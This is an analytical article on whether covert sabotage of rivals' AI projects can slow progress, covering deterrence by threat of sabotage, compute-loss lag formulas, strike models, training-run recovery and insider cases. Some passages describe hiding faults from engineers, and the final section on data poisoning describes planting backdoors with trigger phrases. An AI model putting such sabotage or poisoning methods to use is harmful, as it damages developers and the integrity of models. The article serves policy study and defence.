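# Covert interference with AI development: whether it can slow progress, and what follows for stability without coordination

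## What covert interference is, and what a world without coordination means

Covert interference with AI development is action meant to slow or damage someone else's AI work while hiding who did it or that it happened. A government might break into a rival's computing cluster, an employee might spoil a colleague's experiment, or campaigners might plant bad data in the sources developers collect from. Research on the subject is part of the wider study of how states compete over advanced AI, and it took shape in the mid-2020s as talk of a race between the United States and China spread. When no agreement limits what either side builds, each has some reason to secretly hold the other back.

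### Spying, sabotage, open attack and lawful restriction

The US Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. In *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a report for the US Congress, DeVine (2022) distinguishes covert operations, which hide the sponsor, from clandestine operations, which hide the activity itself.

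Interference with AI development can conceal who carried it out, or conceal that it happened at all. If a data centre loses power in suspicious circumstances, the developer knows what it has lost and tries to establish who was responsible (attribution). If a model turns out worse than its developer hoped, the developer may never suspect an outsider. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes an intruder's work harder to notice. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.) Covert interference can still be exposed, and the American statute requires the President to set out in writing how the government will respond if each type of covert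 activity becomes public.

Spying takes information without disrupting the project, as when an intelligence service reads a laboratory's messages to learn how far its work has got. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a project's equipment, data, software or results, whether covert or open. In an open attack, by computer or by missile, the attacker does not try to pass the damage off as an accident. Lawful restriction is imposed openly under a state's own laws. Export controls, for instance, require a seller to obtain a licence before shipping advanced chips abroad. The target may resent a chip ban as much as a cyberattack, but it knows who imposed the ban and can respond with trade measures or talks.

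Hendrycks and colleagues arrange hostile measures on an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They put stealing a model on the same rung as covert sabotage, but the effects differ. Theft does not slow the victim, who still has the original, and it may make the thief much faster.

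States have the most practice at covert interference. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) cite operations against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Those were all state weapons programmes, and Barnett and Scher leave open whether governments have a comparable record of sabotaging private companies, which do most of the frontier AI work. Companies could also sabotage a competitor to profit from the delay, but they would risk prosecution and ruinous lawsuits.

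Insiders can interfere with AI development without a foreign sponsor. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who, by its account, "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July of that year because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and said its official projects were not harmed. These are one party's claims in a lawsuit, and the company has reason to play down the damage. Activists have also tried to interfere. Futurism described a campaign, launched in January 2026, to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data from the web. Its members reportedly work for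 large AI companies themselves.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Developers need compute, data, algorithms and staff to build one, and an adversary could in principle interfere with any of these.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. The chips process enormous amounts of text and other material, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The resulting numbers, called model weights, make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Because a long run can fail for many innocent reasons, engineers regularly save checkpoints,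 which are copies of the model during training from which they can restart.

Compute is the easiest of the four inputs to see and count. Hendrycks and colleagues note that few companies can make the most advanced chips and that leading developers spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. They also cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its results on standard tests. That figure probably overstates the effect of compute somewhat, since a developer that can afford more chips can usually afford better researchers and data too. But it explains why so much thinking about slowing AI begins with hardware, as developers cannot train models on chips that arrive late or break down.

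Data is harder to guard because so much of it comes from outside. Developers gather text from the public web, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that they now also train systems with the help of other AIs. Corrupted data can leave a model with faults that its developers discover late or not at all. Algorithms are the methods and code that turn data and compute into a working model, and an error in them can waste a run without damaging any machines. Staff are a weak point because they write that code, choose the data and hold the passwords, but they also provide much of the defence because they notice and fix problems.

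A project's exposure to interference depends on which stage of development produces the dangerous ability. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Barnett and Scher reason that if progress depends on huge pre-training runs, rivals could find and disrupt them fairly easily. If a modest amount of post-training on an existing model is enough, outsiders might get no warning and have little to target.

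### Why a rival would interfere

The motive that strategists discuss most is fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist its holder. In these discussions, the advantage usually comes from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI-designed systems that could track down nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or an impenetrable missile defence. Any of these would weaken the ability to retaliate, which nuclear deterrence depends on.

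It is far from settled whether AI could do this. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. Yet Rendall and colleagues add that the worry, even if unfounded, might make states quicker to attack in a crisis. A government acts on what it believes about a rival's project, and official rhetoric shapes that belief. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. But a state may launch a preventive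 attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, merely because it expects a future threat.

Some governments might instead fear that a rival will lose control of what it builds. Much of this concern is about intelligence recursion, fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors, possibly at increasing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up the whole field only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Developers could not safely rehearse the later stages on a large scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that proceeding at full speed with present safeguards would probably lead to loss of control.

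The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* combines the two fears into a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can threaten its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Rivals have reason to stop it in both cases. This reasoning holds only if the project succeeds. A programme that produces a somewhat better model leaves its rivals little worse off, and in the early stages outsiders may be unable to tell which kind of programme they are seeing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a case in which an American project keeps control of a recursion and still provokes Beijing, even though it produces no superintelligence or superweapon.

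The two fears also call for different kinds of slowing. A state that fears domination wants to hold its rival back while continuing its own work. A state that fears loss of control gains little from slowing its rival if it then hurries towards the same unsolved problem itself. Interference that only changes who is ahead could therefore count as a success for the first state but a failure for the second.

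### What "without coordination" means

Barnett and Scher argue that to slow or halt AI development when it becomes dangerous, humanity must be able to impose restrictions and, ideally, verify and enforce them. In a world without coordination, rival states have no agreed limits on AI, no verification and no enforcement.

Without agreed limits, there are only red lines, which are stated or implied limits whose crossing brings a response. One government may draw such a line without the other accepting it or knowing exactly where it is. Without verification, each side depends on spies and on what the other chooses to announce, and a state that is holding back has no good way to prove it. Without enforcement, no inspectorate or alliance will act against a dangerous project, so a worried government must either accept the risk or act alone, for example through covert interference.

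States in this position can still talk, trade, control their own exports and even sign a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that a treaty without verification is ineffective because each side will suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

### From an enforced moratorium to mutual sabotage

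The best-known early proposal to stop AI projects by force assumed an agreement between countries and relied on open force. In March 2023, soon after an open letter had asked for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces (Yudkowsky, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*). He wanted states to track every graphics processor sold (the type of chip on which most AI runs) and to lower the permitted amount of compute over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether this was treaty enforcement, since it would fall on countries that had never signed. One replied that supporters of the Biological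 Weapons Convention might well expect action against a non-member that flagrantly ignored the ban.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, kept the threat of sabotage but without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which rivals sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any state's bid for AI dominance. They argued that this was already the default between the great powers. Such a threat can deter by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gains.

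Two months later Barnett and Scher included a similar idea, which they called Threat of Sabotage, among four possible futures. They write for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for the institute as a whole. They assume that superintelligence built in the near term would by default escape human control. They favour the first of the four futures and call the other three reckless. The ratings in the table are their own estimates of each danger in each scenario. "Lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

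| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI work together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
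| Threat of Sabotage | States keep AI capabilities down by threatening each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Light-Touch is the scenario closest to the world of 2025, so the comparison between the last two rows matters most. Moving from Light-Touch to the other scenario lowers the rated danger of losing control and of misuse, but raises that of war. Barnett and Scher say this holds only if states can detect and disrupt a dangerous project faster than its owner can turn it into a decisive advantage. They suspect this may take so much mutual monitoring that the arrangement would come to resemble the Off Switch, which is a form of coordination.

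The ratings also assume that sabotage, or the threat of it, keeps capabilities down. If it does not, the world takes on extra danger of war for little benefit. So one question is how much delay covert interference can cause, where delay means how much later a project reaches a given capability than it would have without interference. Delay differs from the damage done, because a developer that loses a month of computing may lose less than a month of progress if its researchers have other work to do. The other question is how the target responds, and how interference affects who else acquires the technology and the chances of war and of catastrophe.

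## How lost hardware turns into lost time

Losing a data centre delays an AI project less than the price of the building suggests, because most of the chips the project will use next year have not arrived yet. The delay depends on how fast the supply of chips is growing, and a short calculation gives a first estimate.

### Losing chips that are already installed

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips, measured in computing power, grows by a factor of g each year, so that a stock of S becomes S·g^t after t years. An attacker destroys a fraction f of today's stock, but new deliveries continue as planned. The country is then short by a fixed amount, f·S, while its stock keeps growing. After t years it has S·g^t − f·S, or S·g^t·(1 − f·g^(−t)).

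To express the shortfall as time, let L be the lag: how many years earlier the undamaged stock would have been this size. Then S·g^(t − L) = S·g^t·(1 − f·g^(−t)). Dividing both sides by S·g^t and taking logarithms gives

L = −ln(1 − f·g^(−t)) / ln g

If a stock triples every year (g = 3) and an attack destroys 90% of it (f = 0.9), the lag on the day of the attack is 2.1 years, because the stock was a tenth of its pre-attack size 2.1 years earlier. One year later the country has 2.1 times its original stock instead of the 3 times it would have had, and the lag has fallen to about 4 months. After two years it has 8.1 times instead of 9, and the lag is 5 weeks.

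Even the opening figure of 2.1 years overstates the delay to any particular project. A project that needed only as much compute as the country had the day before the attack would wait about seven months for deliveries to restore that amount. If the project needed more than the country had ever had, the attack would delay it less, because the lost chips would be a smaller part of the requirement. Destroying the entire stock would set the country back by one doubling time, because new deliveries would take that long to replace it.

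Tripling each year is slightly too fast for late 2026. *AI chips*, a running record kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for total capacity was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Quarterly sales of compute grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

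Slower growth makes the lag from a loss last longer. With g at 2.5, losing 90% of the stock causes an initial lag of 2.5 years, which shrinks to just under six months one year after the attack. If growth dropped to 1.5-fold a year, the lag one year after the attack would be 2.3 years, and deliveries would take 19 months to replace what the attacker had destroyed.

Such a slowdown is quite possible. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how a country's AI capacity depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, each of which takes a different time to expand. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve that levels off as one input after another runs short. A country with plenty of chips may still lack the electricity or cooling water to run them. Their model is qualitative, so it gives no date for the levelling-off, but it shows a weak point in the formula,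 since deliveries restore capacity only if the new chips can be housed and powered. An attack that destroys servers but leaves the building usable is easier to recover from than one that also cuts the power supply. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, warns in *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) that grid bottlenecks can delay new sites and that the industry depends on transformers, copper and rare earths.

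Owners have strong financial reasons to rebuild quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. It is less certain that owners could raise the money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. They would then need outside finance to keep building, and lenders might be reluctant to fund a site that has just been attacked.

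### Losing chips that have yet to be made

An attacker can also cut deliveries instead of destroying existing stock, for example by stopping shipments or damaging factories. If deliveries fall by a fraction p and stay down, the stock after t years is S + (1 − p)·S·(g^t − 1). The lag starts at zero, because no working chips are lost, and climbs towards −ln(1 − p)/ln g. For a 90% cut and threefold annual growth, that limit is 2.1 years, the same as the initial lag from destroying 90% of the stock.

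| Time since the loss | 90% of stock lost, g = 3 | 90% of stock lost, g = 2.5 | 90% of deliveries lost, g = 3 | 90% of deliveries lost, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | None | None |
| 1 year | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 18 months | 18 months |
| 3 years | 11 days | 3 weeks | 22 months | 24 months |

When a country's stock of chips triples in a year, that year's deliveries are twice the stock it started with. Blocking them all would therefore withhold more compute than destroying every chip the country had at the start of the year. But blocking deliveries takes time to have an effect. A government that fears a breakthrough within months gains almost nothing from stopping a factory, because its rival already has the chips it will use.

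These figures assume that the cut lasts. If deliveries stopped for one year and then returned to the level originally planned, the lag at threefold growth would be one year when deliveries resumed and would shrink to less than three months after another year. If the factories instead had to restart from the output they had reached before the stoppage, the whole schedule would stay a year behind.

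### How concentrated the hardware is

Whether anyone could destroy 90% of a country's AI compute depends on how many sites it is spread across. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tracks the growth of large installations up to early 2025, when the leading ones had more than 100,000 chips. Capacity is usually measured in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled roughly every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100 equivalents. It reached 300,000 in June 2025. Companies build on this scale partly because a larger site makes it easier to train a more capable model.

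In September 2026, the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. At the current growth rate, losing all of them would initially set the world's stock back by about eight months, but a year later the setback would have shrunk to ten or eleven weeks.

A single site matters much less. The world's total AI compute passed 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so a site of 300,000 would be about 2% of it. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of the processors it designed with Google, enough for nearly seven such sites. The owner of a damaged site may still struggle to buy replacements, since other customers want the same chips.

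Iran has already attacked commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026 it targeted two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The damage caused regional outages. About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among its possible military targets in the Gulf. It later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* cites a WIRED report that Iran made its threats because AI was used for military targeting in Iran.

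The attacks showed that cheap drones can put expensive computing equipment out of action. But the attacks are weak evidence about delays to AI development, because Help Net Security doesn't give the length of the outages or report a setback to any AI developer's research. Iran also acted openly, which brings risks of escalation that a covert attacker would hope to avoid.

### A model of strikes on compute

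*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a 2026 model, estimates how much military strikes on compute would delay each country's progress to superintelligence. It tests an assumption behind *Superintelligence Strategy*, that AI projects are easier to attack than to defend. The model's author notes that the work predates, and does not represent, the views of the Center for AI Safety, whose director co-wrote that strategy.

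The author first sets the amount of effective compute a country would need. Effective compute combines hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, so a method that halves the processing needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of the same chips. The author takes the growth of the world's hardware from a forecast by Romeo Dean, the spread of each country's chips across sites from Epoch AI's data, and the rate at which compute produces better algorithms from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. China begins with about 14% of the world's compute. The author lowers this to 9% by the date of the strikes, assuming that tighter controls will partly close off imports, smuggling and remote use of chips abroad. The author then removes some of the compute and measures how much later each country reaches the amount it needs.

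In the minimal scenario, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50% to 90% of existing compute hardly changes the date of superintelligence because, as the lag formula shows, later deliveries soon far exceed the loss. Attacks on chip production have a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but they work best early, when there is little evidence that a dangerous system is coming. By the time powerful models have made the threat obvious, most of the chips needed for the remaining work are already in place.

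Medium strikes hit data centres and the supply chain together. The longest possible delay grows only a little, but the strikes remain useful later on, because a country that has lost its stock depends more on new chips. In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the stock and then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month. This slows the target far more. Extra compute brings diminishing returns in research, so each further cut slows research more when little compute is left.

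None of the scenarios produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. For open strikes at any date, the author suggests assuming a delay of roughly one to five years. Even the shorter delays would be hard to achieve, because the author expects that an attacker would need to hit several dozen targets, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power.

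The defender can also recover much of the loss by reallocating compute, without buying extra chips. In one version of the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all later deliveries to its leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research and training. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After a lighter attack on the supply chain alone, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

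That result follows from the small share of the world's compute that the leading developers use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's disclosed power capacity corresponds to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which is roughly a ninth of the world total in January 2026. A large civilian stock gives governments chips they could gather, though they also have other reasons for gathering or scattering their chips.

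Several of the model's assumptions favour the defender. The defender's government pays whatever is needed to keep building on schedule, although the author accepts that strikes would frighten off private investors and insurers. It can also take most of the country's AI chips from their owners, which is a political assumption as much as a technical one. Algorithms also improve faster and faster as AI takes over more of the research. Without that acceleration, software would make up for less of the missing hardware and the strikes would cause a longer delay. The model leaves out attacks on anything except compute, so it cannot be used to estimate how much delay the loss of key staff or a corrupted codebase would add.

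### What open strikes imply for covert action

A covert attacker who damages hardware can hardly do as much harm as an air force, because one fire or power failure might pass for an accident but dozens in the same month would not. The delay from open strikes is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the delay from hidden damage to compute alone, provided the timing and the target are the same and the developer notices what it has lost.

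The likely delays are far below that limit. A developer with 1.7 million H100 equivalents that lost a site of 300,000 would be without about 18% of its stock. If its compute grew at the current worldwide rate, it would be about eleven weeks behind where it would otherwise have been on the day of the loss, and about four weeks behind a year later.

The developer may not lose even that much research time, because it can choose what to cut. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how an AI developer divides its compute, assumes that at full speed half goes to capability research and 5% to safety work, leaving 45% for everything else. Such a developer could take the whole 18% from its other uses and continue its capability research as before, although it would disappoint customers and lose income. It could also cut safety work, which would make the project more dangerous without slowing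 it.

Hidden interference can delay a developer for longer than an open strike. Suppose a concealed fault makes every chip, old and new, do 20% less useful work. The lag is −ln(0.8)/ln g, or about three months at current growth. That is close to the initial lag from losing the site in the example above, but it does not shrink as new chips arrive, because they have the same fault. The developer also has no reason to order extra chips or ask its government for help, so the lag lasts until somebody finds the cause. But the attacker would have to hide the fault from engineers who watch their machines' performance closely and could well notice a 20% loss.

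The limit also does not apply to interference with data, code or staff, which can waste a developer's time while every chip keeps working. But *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that installed compute keeps growing whatever the developer does, so a project that slows down or pauses reaches each later capability level with more compute. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a developer held up for six months would resume with about 1.6 times as many chips as it had when it stopped, and could use the extra chips to recover some of the lost time.

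### What export controls on chips have achieved

American export controls openly aim to reduce China's supply of chips, and their effects have accumulated over several years. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in total compute at about ten to one.

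Part of this gap comes from differences in spending, not from the controls. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and, according to the same essay, China has no equivalent to that boom. China would probably have less compute even if it could buy any chip it wanted. None of these estimates separates the effect of the controls from that of the spending.

A gap in compute is also, by itself, a poor measure of the gap in capability. If one country has r times as much compute as another and both multiply their compute by g each year, the second country is ln r/ln g years behind in compute. At current growth, a sevenfold gap is a lag of about 2.1 years, and a tenfold gap 2.5 years. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives the United States only a one- to two-year lead, and notes that most technical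 advances in one country soon reach the other.

Comparisons of finished models suggest that the lead may be even smaller. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in computer security at six to seven months. These figures measure China's position imperfectly, because some open-weight models come from other countries and some Chinese models may be closed. Standard tests can also miss weaknesses that appear in practice. Still, a hardware gap nominally worth more than two years seems to have delayed model capabilities by much less.

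Compute may matter more as AI does more of the research, since a developer with ten times the chips can run far more AI researchers. The controls could then have a larger effect on future progress than on the models China has already released. China's own chip industry would weaken that effect. Huawei has built a large AI data centre with its own Ascend chips, though Epoch AI estimates that the site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI site.

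Better software can get more out of such chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes tests of how well AI models optimise code for Ascend hardware. Two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came first and second, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came third. Clark sees this kind of work as a way for China to improve its chips' performance despite the controls.

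## Interfering with training runs, data and staff

A corrupted training run, a misleading experiment or the loss of a key colleague delays a developer but destroys no equipment. Developers already have ways to limit such delays, because large training runs often break down without any interference.

### How developers recover from ordinary failures

The chips in a training run work in step, so a single faulty one can halt the whole job. *MoFa* (2025), a study of how to predict training performance, describes the usual routine, in which the system detects the fault, isolates it, and resumes from the most recent checkpoint, so the developer repeats only the work done since then. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes a faster recovery method, developers using clusters of about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and each step takes about 20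 seconds. At that rate, they save a checkpoint about every 33 minutes, and a crash at a random moment loses about 17 minutes of work on average.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that one recurring job at Meta, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 678 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware, and still spent 95% to 97% of its time training. They estimate that at 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes. If the whole cluster stops for ten minutes each time, it trains only 44% of the time, before counting the work it must repeat. Meta therefore divided the cluster into groups that each train a copy of the model. When a machine fails, its group restarts while the others keep training. This raised the productive share of time to 80%.

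Earlier runs were smaller but often lost more time. *GoCkpt* (2025) mentions one that restarted more than 105 times and never ran longer than 2.8 days without a break. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites a case in which failures wasted 56% of the total time. That survey also supplies the first three rows of the table. The figure for Meta's Llama 3 comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

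| Training run | GPUs | Reported failures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | History (2024 or earlier) |
| Runs in the Acme study | Over 1,000 | One every 1 to 2 days | History (2024 or earlier) |
| ByteDance's MegaScale | 12,288 | Over 100 in several weeks | History (2024 or earlier) |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 16,000 | One hardware failure every 2.8 hours | History (2024) |
| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | Reported in 2026 |
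| Meta's largest cluster | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | Reported in 2026 |

These routines make crashes a poor way to delay anyone. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the older recovery method, one extra crash delays training by about half an hour, including the restart and repeated work. An attacker would need to cause roughly 1,500 crashes to delay the developer by a month, about as many as happen by accident in 19 days. Even if a fairly serious intruder spoiled 30% of the work on a cluster using Meta's new method, the cluster would still be productive 56% of the time, compared with 44% under the older method without interference.

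Faults that don't stop the job are harder to deal with. Chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Such faults and related errors caused 37 of the 678 interruptions in the Meta job. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, they saw a sudden jump in 32 of the model's 2 trillion internal numbers. Engineers who can find that are likely to notice many deliberate faults too, although a saboteur would try to hide them.

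Recovery is also more complicated in reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. Some machines generate the answers while others, called the learner, update the model, and the two groups may run at different speeds. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that to restore a failed learner, the developer needs its saved state and a record of which data it had already used. Newer systems let the machines that generate answers continue while the learner restarts. If dangerous abilities come mainly from post-training, as Barnett and Scher think possible, these newer and less settled recovery methods will matter more than those that protect large pre-training runs.

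### What an undetected fault costs

Checkpoints protect a developer against a fault only from the moment someone notices it, because any copies saved in the meantime may contain the same fault. The cost therefore depends heavily on how long the fault stays hidden. A simple formula captures this:

loss = share of work wasted × time to detection + clean-up

Suppose hidden interference wastes 30% of a developer's work for two months, and the developer then needs a week to find the cause and repair the damage. The interference wastes 0.3 × 61 days, or about 18 days of work, and the week of repairs brings the total loss to about 25 days.

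Apart from clean-up time, a fault can't set a developer back by longer than it stays hidden. To set a developer back a year at the same 30%, an intruder would have to go unnoticed for more than three years. Wasting a larger share would be quicker but easier to spot. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. They could then go back to the last good version. The essay concludes that such sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it.

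In the worst case for a single run, a fault enters at the start, ruins everything and stays hidden until the end. If the run takes three months, the developer loses all three, but repeating it may take less time. If the developer's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and it uses the new chips for the same job, the second attempt takes about ten weeks.

A determined rival could interfere again after each repair, and the losses would then add up. In an essay, MIRI describes two tabletop exercises in which participants acted out an AI race, and the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and the results of such games depend on what the players and organisers already believe about sabotage.

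The formula also leaves out the loss from good methods that researchers wrongly abandon. They run many small experiments to decide which methods to use in a large run. If a corrupted experiment makes a good method look useless, they may drop it and never return to it. The loss then continues after the fault has gone, possibly without anyone noticing. It would be smaller if a rival published the same method.

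### The ByteDance intern

The ByteDance intern case is unusually well documented for interference with AI training, but the people involved disagree about what happened. ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who had spent three years at the company, in August 2024. By the time it confirmed this publicly in October, rumours about the damage had spread widely, including one that he had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported a loss of $10 million.

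ByteDance dismissed such figures as exaggerated. In a statement that Futurism quotes, it said the intern had interfered with a research project in its commercial technology team, without affecting its commercial products or its large models. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a Chinese press report, based on unnamed sources, that one of the company's machine-learning teams struggled to find the source of the disruption.

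In its lawsuit over the alleged code tampering of June and July 2024, ByteDance sought 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode. While the case was pending, a paper on a new way of generating images that Tian had led at ByteDance won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024)).

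The outcome became widely known in October 2026, when Tian gave an interview to Bloomberg about his new company. The court had found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. He also forfeited all his wages. According to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞：曾被字节辞退的实习生田柯宇进军世界模型*, which summarises the interview, Tian admits that he acted wrongly but describes something much smaller than two months of tampering. He says he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that he was retaliating. The finding of breach of contract doesn't establish which account is correct, and ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about his dismissal.

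Even if ByteDance's version is accurate, the delay was modest. An insider with legitimate access interfered for about two months, and the company dismissed him the following month. In the formula, the time to detection is at most two or three months, and the work wasted is some part of one research project. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage, but its claim for compensation also gave it reason to stress the harm. It did lose a talented researcher in the dispute. Investors have since put nearly $30 million into Tian's company, which employs other former ByteDance staff.

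In a second Chinese case, an engineer at a Beijing technology firm deleted 89 terabytes of data belonging to its AI games department on 3 September 2024, including training material the department had collected over years and models it had built. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. The firm had to halt the department's research projects while it tried to recover the data, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). Prosecutors said he had wanted storage space to secretly run an acquaintance's model on the firm's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and his appeal failed.

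In this case, detection took less than a day, so almost all of the loss came from clean-up. The firm had lost much of what it needed to restart from an earlier version. Separate backups therefore limit the delay as much as close monitoring does.

Neither man appears to have been working for a competitor or a foreign state. Both disputes were about access to scarce computing power, which suggests that developers would need to guard against damage by their own staff even without hostile rivals. Neither man seems to have had a plan for staying undetected for long, so we can learn little from these cases about what a trained and well-funded intruder could achieve.

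### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means putting harmful material in a model's training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on so much data. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the percentage mattered much less than the number of poisoned documents.

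Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to plant backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger phrase, which in this case made it produce gibberish. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (internal numbers), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. For the two smaller sizes they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, making 72 models in all.

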